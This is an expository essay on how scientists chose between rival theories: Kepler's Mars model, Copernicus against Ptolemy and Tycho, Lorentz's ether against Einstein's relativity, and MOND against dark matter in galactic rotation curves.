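Kepler began work on Mars in 1600, using Tycho's observations. He kept Ptolemy's circle and equant but arranged them around the Sun. Ptolemy had assumed that the circle's centre lay midway between the Earth and the equant, but Kepler did not assume that it lay midway between the Sun and the equant. This left four unknown numbers. He fitted them to four oppositions, the moments when the Earth is between the Sun and Mars, because Mars then lies in the same direction from both. By his own account he went through the procedure at least seventy times. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"* (Kepler's Discovery) reports that the result matched all twelve oppositions in his table to within 2 arcminutes.

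Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) explains why it fitted so well. Suppose the Sun is at a distance s from the centre and the equant is at a distance 2e − s on the other side. Mars's direction from the Sun is then approximately

M + 2e sin M + es sin 2M in the model, and
M + 2e sin M + (5e²/4) sin 2M in reality.

These agree if s = 5e/4, which divides the line between the Sun and the equant in the ratio 5:3. Kepler's values, 0.113 and 0.072, are close to this ratio.

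But this puts the centre in the wrong place. The model's closest and farthest distances from the Sun are 1 − s and 1 + s, and the real ones are 1 − e and 1 + e, so the distances are right only if s = e. Kepler found the conflict when he worked out distances from how far Mars appeared above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit. For these distances, s had to be between 0.080 and 0.099. He concluded that "something among those things we have assumed must be false", and named two suspects, the circular orbit and the fixed equant. He then moved the centre to the midpoint, which made s about 0.093 and the distances roughly right, but the directions were now wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, close to the 7.4 that the formula gives.

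Ptolemy claimed an accuracy of only 10 arcminutes, so an error of 8 could have come from his observations. Kuhn's *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy* puts the normal error of Tycho's planetary positions at about 4 arcminutes, less than half that of the best ancient observers. Kepler's first model, with only four adjustable numbers, had also matched twelve observations to within 2 arcminutes, which would have been very unlikely if the observations were off by 8. Kepler refused to ignore the 8 arcminutes, and wrote that they alone had shown the way to a reform of all astronomy.

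He could still have kept circles. Two more epicycles, with radii of 3e²/8 and e²/8, would have removed nearly all of the error. The largest new term at the next order, (e³/3)exp(4iM), is only about 0.9 arcminutes, too small for Tycho to have noticed. Gearhart (1985), in *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, likewise finds that one or two extra epicycles would have been enough, and that astronomers of the time had the mathematics to add them.

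But astronomers would have had to fit the radius of each extra epicycle to the data. Kepler used an ellipse and the rule that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Once the eccentricity e is known, the ellipse and this rule determine the size of every term in the series. The same rules worked for the other planets. According to *Johannes Kepler* (2008), he made planetary astronomy nearly 100 times more accurate.

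### What Copernicus gained without better accuracy

Copernicus's system had an advantage that had little to do with its fit. If the planets circle the Sun, then a planet's position as seen from the Earth is its position as seen from the Sun minus the Earth's. Leaving aside eccentricities and starting positions, this is

z = a_P exp(iω_P t) − a_E exp(iω_E t),

where P stands for the planet, E for the Earth, and a for the distance from the Sun. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the first term corresponds to Ptolemy's deferent and the second to his epicycle. For Mercury and Venus it is the other way round. In every case one of the two circles is just the Earth's own motion, which Ptolemy had unknowingly included five times.

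Ptolemy also fitted only directions. He could double the size of both of a planet's circles without changing where it appeared in the sky, so he had to set the scale separately for each planet. In Copernicus's system, the Earth's orbit provides a common scale. Mars's epicycle has to be about 0.66 times as large as its deferent to produce the observed motion, so Mars must be about 1.5 (1/0.66) times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

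Other familiar facts follow from the arrangement. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn appear to move backwards when they are opposite the Sun because that is when the Earth overtakes them. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. Mars's backward arc is longer than Jupiter's, and Jupiter's is longer than Saturn's, because the Earth's motion shifts the apparent position of nearer planets more. Ptolemy's system could reproduce all of this, but only after someone had chosen each planet's circles to fit.

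Writers have disagreed about whether this was good evidence in 1600, before the telescope. The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius had argued in 1581 that it was not, because true conclusions can follow from false premises and an ingenious astronomer can always find another way to derive what everyone already knows. *The case of early Copernicanism* (Crupi, 2023) shows that many later writers agreed. Duhem thought logic favored Copernicus's critics, and Kuhn thought the system's harmony could appeal only to a small and "perhaps irrational" group of astronomers. In 1975 the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued that known facts had strongly supported Copernicus. Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that Copernicus had designed his theory to explain some of those facts, and that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho.

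Crupi defends Lakatos and Zahar with a criterion that does not depend on what Copernicus had in mind. A fact F strongly supports a theory T if F follows from T together with another observed fact E, but not from T alone, and E and F are logically independent. For example, Mars sometimes appears at a right angle to the Sun. If the planets circle the Sun, Mars's orbit must therefore lie outside the Earth's, and Mars must appear to move backwards at opposition. Crupi lists nine facts that support Copernicus's core claims in this way, but not Ptolemy's. This is a good reply to Clavius, because an ingenious astronomer can always derive the known facts somehow, but ingenuity doesn't ensure that the theory will make one of them follow from another.

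Tycho's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, is a harder case. The distances and directions among these bodies are the same as in Copernicus's system, so the nine facts follow from Tycho's too. Crupi avoids this problem by counting Tycho's system as a version of Ptolemy's, whose core claims do not imply the nine facts. But a supporter of Tycho could reasonably say that the core claim was that the planets circle the Sun. I think the linked facts were therefore strong evidence against Ptolemy's separate settings, but not evidence that the Earth moves.

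Tycho also argued against a moving Earth by calculating that, in Copernicus's system, every star would have to dwarf the Sun (Graney 2018, *Of Mites and Men*). Copernicus had to put the stars extremely far away because they showed no sign of the Earth's motion, and at that distance they would have to be enormous to look as wide as they seemed to. Astronomers later learned that this apparent width is an optical effect.

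Crupi himself raises another difficulty, which is that Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, when much of the same evidence was available, yet historians generally think few astronomers accepted it. Crupi prefers the answer that later Greek astronomers did take it up and their work is lost, though he admits this is far from the mainstream view.

### When more parameters make predictions worse

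In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a reason other than harmony for preferring linked numbers. Observations contain both a real pattern and random error. Each additional adjustable number, or parameter, helps a model fit both, but the random error will be different next time. An extra parameter can therefore improve the fit to old data while making predictions of new data worse, which is called overfitting.

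Suppose an astronomer makes twelve observations with a typical error of 2 arcminutes and fits them by least squares, using a model that has k parameters and can represent the true orbit. The typical residual will be 2√(1 − k/12) arcminutes. For new observations at the same twelve points, the typical prediction error will be 2√(1 + k/12) arcminutes. Going from 4 parameters to 10 reduces the typical residual from 1.6 to 0.8 arcminutes but raises the typical prediction error from 2.3 to 2.7.

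Forster and Sober relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data from

log-likelihood of the best fit − k.

The log-likelihood measures how probable the existing data are under the model. By this standard Copernicus had an advantage over Ptolemy, because he could use one set of numbers for the Earth's motion, while Ptolemy had to fit those numbers again for each planet.

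The penalty for extra parameters does not rule out every epicycle. Two more epicycles for Mars would have represented real terms in its orbit, so with enough observations the improvement in fit would have outweighed the penalty. Kepler's ellipse would still have scored better, because it fitted just as well with fewer parameters. But Akaike's formula cannot distinguish Copernicus's system from Tycho's, because both can predict the same planetary positions from the same numbers.

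## Why was the ether given up when it could still be repaired?

Like the astronomers choosing between Copernicus and Tycho, physicists after 1905 had two theories that fitted the observations equally well. Nineteenth-century physicists had come to believe that light was a wave in the ether, an invisible medium that filled all space. When experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz revised the theory until it agreed with the results. Einstein's special theory of relativity made the same predictions without an ether. Most physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory, although no experiment had counted against Lorentz's.

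### What the ether explained

Sound needs air or some other material to travel through, and physicists assumed that light waves also needed something to carry them. *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Janssen and Stachel, 2004) describes how the ether's role grew. Around 1817, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel explained polarized light by supposing that the ether vibrates at right angles to the light's direction of travel. Fluids cannot carry such waves, so the ether had to be something like a stiff solid, though the planets moved through it freely. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell identified light as an electromagnetic wave, and physicists came to think that the ether carried electric and magnetic fields as well.

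The best evidence about how the ether moved was stellar aberration, which James Bradley discovered in the 1720s. Every star appears to shift slightly over the year because of the Earth's velocity. An astronomer has to tilt the telescope a little in the direction of the Earth's motion, as someone walking through vertical rain tilts an umbrella forwards. For a star overhead the tilt is about v/c, where v is the Earth's speed and c is the speed of light, which is about one part in 10,000, or 20 arcseconds. Aberration is easy to explain if the ether stays still while the Earth moves through it. If the Earth carried the nearby ether along, the starlight would share the telescope's motion and no tilt would be needed.

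But if the Earth moves through a still ether, its motion should affect how glass and water bend light. François Arago looked for this effect in 1810, using starlight and a prism, and found none. Fresnel explained why in 1818 by proposing that a moving transparent body drags the light inside it along at a fraction f of the body's speed.

A telescope filled with water shows what f has to be. Light travels through the water at c/n, where n is the refractive index. Meanwhile the tube moves sideways at v and the water carries the light sideways at fv, so the light has to make up the difference by travelling at an angle of n(1 − f)v/c to the tube. Refraction at the surface makes this angle n times smaller than the tilt of the telescope. The tilt is therefore n²(1 − f)v/c, which equals the v/c of an empty telescope only if

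f = 1 − 1/n².

For water f is about 0.44. George Airy later confirmed with a water-filled telescope that the tilt stayed the same. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau tested the formula directly by sending light with and against a stream of water, and measured a difference of about the predicted size.

Fresnel's explanation of his formula was less successful. He thought the water dragged some of the ether along with it. In the early 1870s Wilhelm Veltmann showed that the formula holds for each colour with that colour's own value of n, so the water would have to drag a different amount of ether for each colour. By then many physicists relied on the formula without believing in the mechanism.

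### The experiment of 1887

Fresnel's formula cancels effects about the size of v/c. Maxwell pointed out that the time light takes to travel to a mirror and back should also depend on v²/c², but this is only one part in 100 million, and he thought nobody could measure it. The American physicist Albert Michelson tried in 1881. He detected nothing, but he had overlooked part of the calculation and expected an effect twice as large as he should have. The correct effect was barely larger than his experimental errors. He then built a better apparatus in Cleveland with the chemist Edward Morley.

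Their interferometer used a half-silvered glass to split a beam of light in two. The halves travelled at right angles to each other, bounced between mirrors, and met again in a telescope, where they produced a pattern of bright and dark bands, or fringes. The pattern moves by one fringe if one beam falls a wavelength further behind the other. Suppose the ether streams past at speed v along one of the two paths, each of length L. A round trip along the stream takes

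L/(c + v) + L/(c − v) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/c²),

and a round trip across it takes

2L/√(c² − v²) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/2c²).

The beam that travels along the stream therefore arrives later by Lv²/c³, which is Lv²/(λc²) wavelengths, where λ is the wavelength. Nobody can stop the Earth to see the pattern without this delay, but turning the apparatus by 90° exchanges the two beams and moves the pattern by twice as much. With L = 11 m, v = 30 km/s and λ = 550 nm, the expected shift is

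2Lv²/(λc²) = (2 × 11 m × 10⁻⁸)/(550 × 10⁻⁹ m) = 0.4 fringes.

*On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* describes how Michelson and Morley mounted the mirrors on a stone slab about 1.5 metres square and floated it on mercury. They kept it turning once every six minutes, because stopping it strained the stone. At each of 16 marks around the circle, one of them measured the position of the clearest fringe. They recorded six turns at a time, around noon and around six in the evening, on four days in July.

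Michelson and Morley expected a shift of 0.4 fringes, and the residual was the absence of that shift. The shift they observed was certainly less than a twentieth of what they expected, and probably less than a fortieth. Since the shift should grow with the square of the Earth's speed relative to the ether, that speed was probably less than a sixth of the Earth's orbital speed. The solar system's motion might by chance have cancelled the Earth's orbital motion that month, so they planned to repeat the experiment every three months. Janssen and Stachel report that Michelson and Morley dropped this plan.

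### Lorentz's repairs

The obvious repair was to let the Earth carry the ether along, as George Gabriel Stokes had proposed in 1845, so that no ether would stream through the laboratory. To explain aberration as well, Stokes assumed that the ether flowed without rotating and was at rest relative to the Earth's surface. Lorentz showed in 1886 that the ether could not meet both conditions. Fizeau's result was another problem, because it required Fresnel's formula even if the Earth dragged the ether. In a lecture of 1898, Lorentz still thought a dragged ether would be simpler and more natural, and regretted that aberration ruled it out.

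George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 independently proposed that bodies shrink along their direction of motion through the ether by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). This makes the two round trips in the interferometer take exactly the same time. The contraction shortens an 11-metre path by only 55 nanometres, a tenth of a wavelength.

Lorentz had a physical reason for the proposal. He had calculated that a set of electric charges in balance at rest would stay in balance while moving through the ether if it became shorter by exactly this factor. A solid body would therefore contract if the forces between its molecules behaved like electric forces. Lorentz recognized that this was only a plausibility argument, since purely electrostatic forces cannot hold a body in a stable shape.

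In 1895 he introduced a quantity he called local time,

t′ = t − vx/c²,

where x is the position along the direction of motion. When he used it in place of ordinary time, Maxwell's equations for a moving system took the same form as for one at rest, apart from effects of the size of v²/c². Any pattern of light and dark that can occur at rest can then also occur in motion, which explained at a stroke why so many experiments had found nothing.

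Local time also gave Fresnel's formula. A light wave in water at rest depends on time and position through t − nx/c. Replacing t with t′ gives t − (n/c + v/c²)x, so the wave moves relative to the water at about c/n − v/n². Adding the water's own speed gives c/n + (1 − 1/n²)v. Nothing drags the ether in this derivation, so the difficulty about colours disappears.

In 1899, and more fully in 1904, Lorentz extended the method to effects of every size. In modern notation, the equations that relate a system at rest in the ether to a moving one are

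x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

To explain the experiments, he now had to assume that motion through the ether changed masses, forces and the rates of physical processes, as well as lengths.

In 1905 Einstein derived the same equations from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion, and the speed of light in empty space does not depend on the motion of its source. He concluded that space and time themselves differ from what Newton had assumed. *Lorentz, Poincaré, and Einstein* (2025) stresses that Einstein replaced the premises behind Lorentz's formulas rather than merely repairing the formulas. Still, once physicists had fully worked out Lorentz's theory, it made the same predictions as Einstein's. Measurements of how the mass of fast electrons depends on speed, for example, tested both theories at once.

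### Was the contraction ad hoc?

Scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc if its only purpose is to save a theory from a particular failure. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the contraction as an example, claiming it had no other testable consequences. Michel Janssen's dissertation, *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, recounts how Adolf Grünbaum refuted this in 1959 by pointing to an experiment that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published in 1932.

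Kennedy and Thorndike used an interferometer with arms of different lengths, L₁ and L₂. If moving bodies contract and nothing else changes, the difference between the two travel times is

2(L₁ − L₂)/√(c² − v²).

With equal arms this is zero at any speed. With unequal arms it changes as the Earth's speed through the ether changes over the day and the year, so the fringes should move. Kennedy and Thorndike saw no such movement, which showed that the hypothesis of contraction alone was testable and false.

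Lorentz's full theory passed the same test. It implies that the atoms in the lamp vibrate more slowly when they are moving, by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). The number of wavelengths by which one beam lags is the frequency multiplied by the time difference, so the lower frequency cancels the change in the time difference. The slower vibrations were already part of Lorentz's theory by 1899, so he had not added them to deal with this experiment.

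Popper conceded that the contraction was testable, but said it was less testable than Einstein's theory and so still ad hoc to some degree. Lakatos thought Popper had confused two complaints, that a hypothesis has no independent tests and that it has them but passes none. He argued that only the second applied to the contraction. Rayleigh in 1902 and DeWitt Brace in 1904 had tested whether the contraction made transparent materials split light into two rays, and found no sign that it did.

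Lakatos's distinction is useful, but it treats the contraction as a separate hypothesis. By 1904 the contraction belonged to a set of equations that also covered Fizeau's experiment with moving water, the rates of clocks and the masses of electrons. Hall's law of gravity had an exponent fitted to the data, but these equations contained no constant that Lorentz could adjust. They contained v, the Earth's speed through the ether, but no experiment could measure it.

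### Miller's ether wind

In the 1920s Dayton Miller, a physicist in Cleveland, reported measuring the Earth's speed through the ether. He built a larger interferometer than Michelson and Morley's, floated it in the same mercury trough, and took many of his readings on Mount Wilson in California. If he was right, both Einstein's theory and Lorentz's were wrong. Much of Einstein's correspondence from 1925 to 1927 dealt with Miller's claim (Buchwald, Illy and colleagues, 2018, *Introduction to Volume 15 of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*).

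The signal was small. *Old and new ether-drift experiments* gives its average amplitude on Mount Wilson as 0.044 fringes, whereas an ether stream of 30 km/s should have produced 0.56. The old formula converts the measured amplitude to a speed of about 8.4 km/s.

In 1955, after Miller's death, Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed his data and attributed the signal mainly to uneven temperatures in the hut. Physicists generally accepted this explanation, but the evidence for it was weaker than the usual accounts suggest. *Old and new ether-drift experiments* points out in Miller's defence that Shankland's group admitted they could not establish a general quantitative link between the signal and the temperatures.

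Roberts gives a better explanation in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result*. In one typical run of 20 turns, the fringes drifted by about six fringe widths, roughly 100 times the signal that Miller extracted. Miller averaged the turns and subtracted the drift as if it were linear, which it was not. He then averaged the two halves of the turn, because an ether wind should produce the same reading after every half turn. This processing removes all variation slower than one cycle per half turn. Since slow drifts are usually larger than fast ones, the remaining drift tends to look like a wave that repeats every half turn. Drift alone could therefore produce the pattern Miller was looking for.

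Roberts also estimated the drift separately in 67 of Miller's runs. He set aside 14 in which the apparatus was too unstable, found no signal in the other 53, and concluded that any speed through the ether was below 6 km/s. This limit depends on his assumption that the drift was as smooth as the data allow, but his criticism of Miller's averaging doesn't depend on that assumption. Michelson and Morley had used a similar method but claimed only an upper limit, which Roberts considers still valid.

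Later experiments rule out Miller's wind. Nagel, Parker and colleagues (2014), in *Direct Terrestrial Test of Lorentz Symmetry in Electrodynamics to 10⁻¹⁸*, compared the frequencies of microwaves in two sapphire cylinders set at right angles, cooled with liquid helium and rotated once every 100 seconds for a year. They saw a small variation twice per rotation, which they attributed mainly to magnetic fields. An effect from outside the laboratory would also change as the Earth turned, and they found no such change. They measured the relative difference in frequency as (9.2 ± 10.7) × 10⁻¹⁹. In Michelson and Morley's experiment, a 30 km/s ether wind would have changed the round-trip speed of light by about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is billions of times more.

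### Choosing between theories that fit equally well

None of these limits counts against Lorentz's theory, because it also predicts that nobody will detect the ether. Physicists therefore needed some other reason to prefer Einstein's.

Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that Einstein's approach was the better guide to new theories, and that its success came in 1915, when general relativity explained Mercury's 43 arcseconds. Janssen rejects this account. Lorentz had used his equations to derive Fresnel's formula in 1895, much as Max Laue later did from Einstein's theory, and in 1899 he had derived the revised law of motion that Max Planck published in 1906. His equations were therefore a productive guide too. And if Mercury had been the deciding evidence, preferring Lorentz's theory would have been reasonable until November 1915. Janssen thinks there was already a good reason, unrelated to Mercury,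 to prefer Einstein's.

Janssen's own explanation is that Einstein's theory accounted for something Lorentz's left as a coincidence. Maxwell's equations keep the same form under Lorentz's transformation, a property called Lorentz invariance. To explain why experiments found no motion through the ether, Lorentz had to assume that the laws for every other force in matter have this property too. In *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, Janssen treats the two theories as rival interpretations of this invariance. The laws for unrelated forces happen to share it in Lorentz's theory, whereas in Einstein's they share it because it belongs to space and time, where all the forces act. Janssen argues that when scientists can find a common cause, they should prefer it to a repeated coincidence.

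The philosopher Harvey Brown disagrees. In his view, a moving rod contracts because of the forces inside it, and the structure of space and time merely summarizes how the laws for those forces behave. If so, Einstein's theory does not explain why the laws share the property either. But Brown's objection is about whether the laws or the geometry are more basic, and neither account needs an ether at rest.

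Einstein had also noticed a difficulty that involved no failed prediction. The same current flows in a coil of wire whether a magnet moves past the coil or the coil moves past the magnet at the same speed. Ether theory explained the two cases differently, depending on which object was moving through the ether. In *From Drag to Invariance*, Weinstein (2025) counts this difficulty among the pressures that led Einstein to relativity.

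Over the nineteenth century the ether lost most of its physical properties. Fresnel's ether had a density, and moving water could drag it. Lorentz's could not move at all, and it only carried the fields and defined what was truly at rest. Lorentz insisted that fields must exist in something, and Janssen thinks this argument is better than most historians allow. But even if fields need a medium, the medium does not need a state of rest, and removing that state changed none of the theory's predictions.

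Physicists gave up the ether because it no longer helped to explain anything. No residual was left that could decide the matter, whereas astronomers had given up Vulcan because they searched for it and did not find it. Abandoning the ether would have been much harder to justify before 1905, because nobody yet had another account of why Lorentz's equations worked. Lorentz knew Einstein's theory well and admired it, but he believed in the ether until he died in 1928.

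## Do galactic rotation curves show missing matter or wrong laws?

In the outer parts of galaxies, stars and gas move too fast for the gravity of the matter that telescopes can detect. The two main explanations are that galaxies contain a great deal of unseen matter, or that the accepted laws fail where gravity is very weak. Unlike Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, these explanations make different predictions. Changing the laws accounts surprisingly well for individual galaxies, but unseen matter accounts much better for clusters of galaxies and the early universe.

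### Flat rotation curves

A rotation curve is a graph of orbital speed against distance from a galaxy's centre. An object in a circular orbit of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. If M is the mass inside the orbit, and we treat it as roughly spherical, gravity supplies an acceleration of GM/r². Setting these equal gives

v² = GM/r.

Once an orbit encloses nearly all the mass, the enclosed mass M stops growing with the radius r, and orbital speed should fall in proportion to 1/√r. In the solar system, for example, Neptune is 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and moves about 5.5 times more slowly. Most of a spiral galaxy's light comes from its inner part, so astronomers expected speeds to fall similarly further out.

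Astronomers measure orbital speeds from the Doppler effect, which shifts light to longer wavelengths on the side of the galaxy moving away from us and to shorter ones on the other side. In 1970 Vera Rubin and Kent Ford published speeds for 67 clouds of glowing gas in the Andromeda galaxy, out to about 78,000 light-years from its centre. Five years later Morton Roberts and Robert Whitehurst used a radio telescope to trace Andromeda's hydrogen to nearly 100,000 light-years and found that the speed hardly fell with distance. In 1978 Rubin, Ford and Norbert Thonnard reported nearly flat curves for ten bright spirals, and Albert Bosma's doctoral thesis gave radio measurements for 25 galaxies.

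Bosma's measurements were especially important because hydrogen often extends well beyond the stars. Within the visible disc, astronomers could explain several of Rubin's curves by assuming that the stars were somewhat heavier than expected. That assumption could not explain gas still moving at full speed where there was almost no starlight.

The mass inside an orbit of radius r is M = v²r/G, so if the speed v stays constant, the mass must grow in proportion to the radius. A speed of 200 km/s at 50,000 light-years requires about 140 billion solar masses inside the orbit, and the same speed at 100,000 light-years requires twice as much.

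### Dark matter halos

The usual explanation is that each galaxy lies inside a much larger halo of dark matter, which neither emits nor absorbs light. If the halo's density falls as 1/r², the mass inside radius r grows in proportion to r and the rotation curve is flat. Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues point out in *Hunting dark matter* (2026) that such a halo would have infinite mass if it went on forever, so the density has to fall faster beyond some radius. They put the density of dark matter near the Sun at between a third and two thirds of a proton's mass per cubic centimetre. Researchers who study neural networks have borrowed the term "dark matter" for what feature dictionaries leave out.

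If dark matter exists, it makes up about 27% of the universe's energy, while ordinary matter makes up about 5%. It cannot all be faint stars or cold gas, because the amounts of light elements formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang limit how much ordinary matter there is. No known particle has the right properties either. Dark matter is therefore a bolder proposal than Neptune was. It keeps the law of gravity but adds a new kind of matter that nobody has observed except through its apparent gravitational effects.

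Halo models are also flexible. To fit one rotation curve, astronomers usually adjust at least two numbers, such as the halo's mass and how strongly that mass is concentrated towards the centre. They can fit most galaxies this way, so a good fit to a single galaxy is weak evidence that its halo exists.

### Milgrom's constant

In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed that galaxies contain no dark matter and that Newton's laws fail at very low accelerations. His theory, modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), adds one constant of nature, an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². In *MOND vs. dark matter in light of historical parallels*, Milgrom (2019) argues that physicists had never tested the standard laws independently at such accelerations. Even distant Neptune accelerates towards the Sun at about 55,000 times a₀, whereas the Sun accelerates towards the centre of the Milky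 Way at only about twice a₀.

Well above a₀, MOND agrees with Newton. Well below it, the acceleration a obeys

a²/a₀ = GM/r², so a = √(GMa₀)/r.

In a circular orbit a is v²/r. The radius then cancels, which leaves

v⁴ = GMa₀.

The speed therefore depends on the mass of ordinary matter but not on the distance, so the rotation curve is flat. For a galaxy of 10¹¹ solar masses, GM is 1.33 × 10³¹ m³/s², so v⁴ is 1.6 × 10²¹ m⁴/s⁴ and v is about 200 km/s, a typical speed for a large spiral. The new law should take over from Newton's around r = √(GM/a₀), which for this galaxy is about 35,000 light-years.

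Milgrom later derived the same behaviour from a symmetry. Multiplying every distance and every time in a galaxy by the same factor β leaves speeds unchanged and divides accelerations by β. Newton's GM/r² is divided by β², so the larger galaxy would break Newton's law, but √(GMa₀)/r is divided by β, so the low-acceleration law still holds.

These principles do not determine what happens near a₀. Astronomers join the two regimes with a function μ in the equation μ(x)a = GM/r², where x = a/a₀. Two common choices are μ = x/(1 + x) and μ = x/√(1 + x²). When the acceleration equals a₀, it is 2 times the Newtonian value with the first function and about 1.4 times with the second.

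### What MOND predicted in advance

Duerr and Wolf (2023) note in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* that flat rotation curves do not count as a prediction of MOND, because Milgrom designed the theory to produce them. But other regularities followed from the theory before astronomers had good data on them.

MOND predicted the exact relation v⁴ = GMa₀ between a galaxy's rotation speed v and its total mass of stars and gas M, with the same constant a₀ for every galaxy. Astronomers already knew that brighter spirals rotate faster, but MOND specified the fourth power of the speed and used mass rather than brightness. Later measurements agreed with this relation. MOND also implied that the discrepancy should begin wherever the acceleration v²/r drops to a₀, so in galaxies so faint and spread out that the acceleration is below a₀ everywhere, it should reach all the way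 to the centre. Few such galaxies had usable rotation curves in 1983, but they later turned out to behave this way.

In 2016 Stacy McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert combined much of this evidence in what they called the radial acceleration relation. At about 2,700 points in 153 galaxies, they compared the observed acceleration g_obs = v²/r with g_bar, the acceleration that the visible stars and gas should produce under Newton's law. A single curve described all the points:

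g_obs = g_bar / (1 − exp(−√(g_bar/a₀))).

They adjusted only one number, a₀, which came out at 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². When g_bar is small, the formula reduces to g_obs = √(g_bar·a₀), as MOND requires. The scatter was 0.13 dex, so points typically lay within a factor of 1.35 of the curve, and measurement error could account for most of the scatter.

If dark matter supplies most of the gravity in the outer parts of galaxies, it is hard to explain why the visible matter alone is enough to predict the total acceleration, because a galaxy's halo and visible matter have a complicated history of mergers, bursts of star formation and escaping gas. Duerr and Wolf also mention Renzo's rule, that each bump in a galaxy's light has a matching bump in its rotation curve. They find this surprising in galaxies where dark matter should dominate, since a smooth halo should hide the effect of a small clump of stars.

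Supporters of dark matter reply that the relation may emerge as galaxies form. In 2017 Aaron Ludlow and colleagues found a similarly tight relation among galaxies in EAGLE, computer simulations that include dark matter and ordinary gas. These simulations use adjustable recipes for how exploding stars and black holes heat the gas. Changing the recipes mostly moved galaxies along the relation instead of away from it, even when the galaxies were unrealistic in other ways, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The simulations show that dark matter is compatible with the relation, but nobody had derived it from dark matter in advance, whereas MOND had implied it more than thirty years earlier, using one constant.

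### Clusters of galaxies

MOND is less successful with galaxy clusters. Astronomers can estimate a cluster's total mass from the hot gas it contains, because hotter gas takes stronger gravity to hold in place. Combes (2026), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, did this for 106 clusters mapped in X-rays. The clusters needed 4 to 10 times less mass under MOND than under Newton's law, but still more than astronomers can see. Combes suggests that the rest is ordinary matter that gives off too little light to detect, perhaps dense clouds of cold gas. This could be right, since astronomers have yet to find all the ordinary matter they think exists, but it means that MOND also needs unseen mass.

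The best-known case is the Bullet Cluster, where two clusters have passed through each other. Their galaxies were far enough apart that they mostly missed one another, but their gas clouds collided and slowed down, so the gas now lies between the two groups of galaxies. The gas has several times the mass of the stars, so if there were no other matter, gravity should be strongest near the gas. In 2006 Douglas Clowe and colleagues mapped the gravity from how it bends light from more distant galaxies, and found that it was strongest near the two groups of galaxies. Dark matter would explain this if its particles rarely collide, because it would have passed through with the galaxies.

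In an undisturbed galaxy, dark and visible matter share the same centre, so a dark matter halo is hard to distinguish from a change in the law of gravity. The collision separated the gas from the galaxies. Yetman (2023), in *Annotated bibliography*, summarizes the philosopher Robert Hudson's argument that this evidence is valuable because astronomers sought it to answer a specific question, and that agreement between several methods alone would have counted for much less.

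Defenders of MOND reply that they already knew clusters needed extra mass even under MOND. If that mass consists of compact objects or dense clouds, it would also have passed through the collision. This fairly answers the claim that the Bullet Cluster refutes MOND outright, but it doesn't restore MOND's original advantage of requiring no unseen mass.

### The early universe

For about its first 380,000 years, the universe was a hot plasma in which light and ordinary matter moved together. Gravity pulled the plasma into denser regions and the pressure of the light pushed it back out, which produced sound waves. When the plasma cooled into atoms, the light escaped, and astronomers now observe it as the cosmic microwave background. The waves left slightly hotter and cooler patches in this light, and a graph of their strength against their size has a series of peaks.

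Gravity would act on dark matter, but the pressure of light would not. Dark matter would therefore stay in the dense regions while the plasma moved in and out, which would strengthen the third peak in particular. In 1999 McGaugh calculated the peaks for a universe with only ordinary matter, and correctly predicted the ratio of the first peak to the second. But the third peak turned out to be about as high as the second, far higher than it could be without dark matter.

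The existence of galaxies is also hard to explain with ordinary matter alone. The patches in the cosmic microwave background show that the density of ordinary matter varied by only about one part in 100,000 when the light escaped. Under standard gravity, such variations grow roughly in proportion to the universe's expansion. The universe has expanded about 1,100-fold since then, so the variations would have reached only about one per cent by now, too little for galaxies to exist. Dark matter could have begun to clump earlier, because light did not push it apart, and ordinary matter would then have fallen into the clumps.

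MOND in its original form modifies Newton's theory, so it makes no predictions about light or the expansion of space, and cosmologists need a theory that covers both. In 2004 Jacob Bekenstein published a relativistic version called TeVeS. In 2017 astronomers detected gravitational waves and light from the same pair of colliding neutron stars within two seconds of each other, after a journey of about 130 million years. This ruled out TeVeS, which predicted that the two would travel at different speeds. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik proposed another relativistic version in 2021 that fits the microwave background, and Duerr and Wolf regard it as the main version that nobody has refuted. It fits because it also adds something unseen, a field that behaves much like dark matter in the early universe.

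### Wide binary stars

Some pairs of stars orbit each other thousands of AU apart. The gravitational acceleration toward a star like the Sun falls to a₀ at about 7,000 AU. Chae and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* that a region this small contains far too little dark matter to affect the orbit. If these stars moved faster than Newton's law allows, dark matter could not be the reason.

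In MOND, the pull of the whole Milky Way changes how two stars within it attract each other, which weakens the predicted departure from Newton to a modest one. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) gives the usual prediction as a pull 35–40% stronger than Newton's, which raises the stars' speeds by about 18%.

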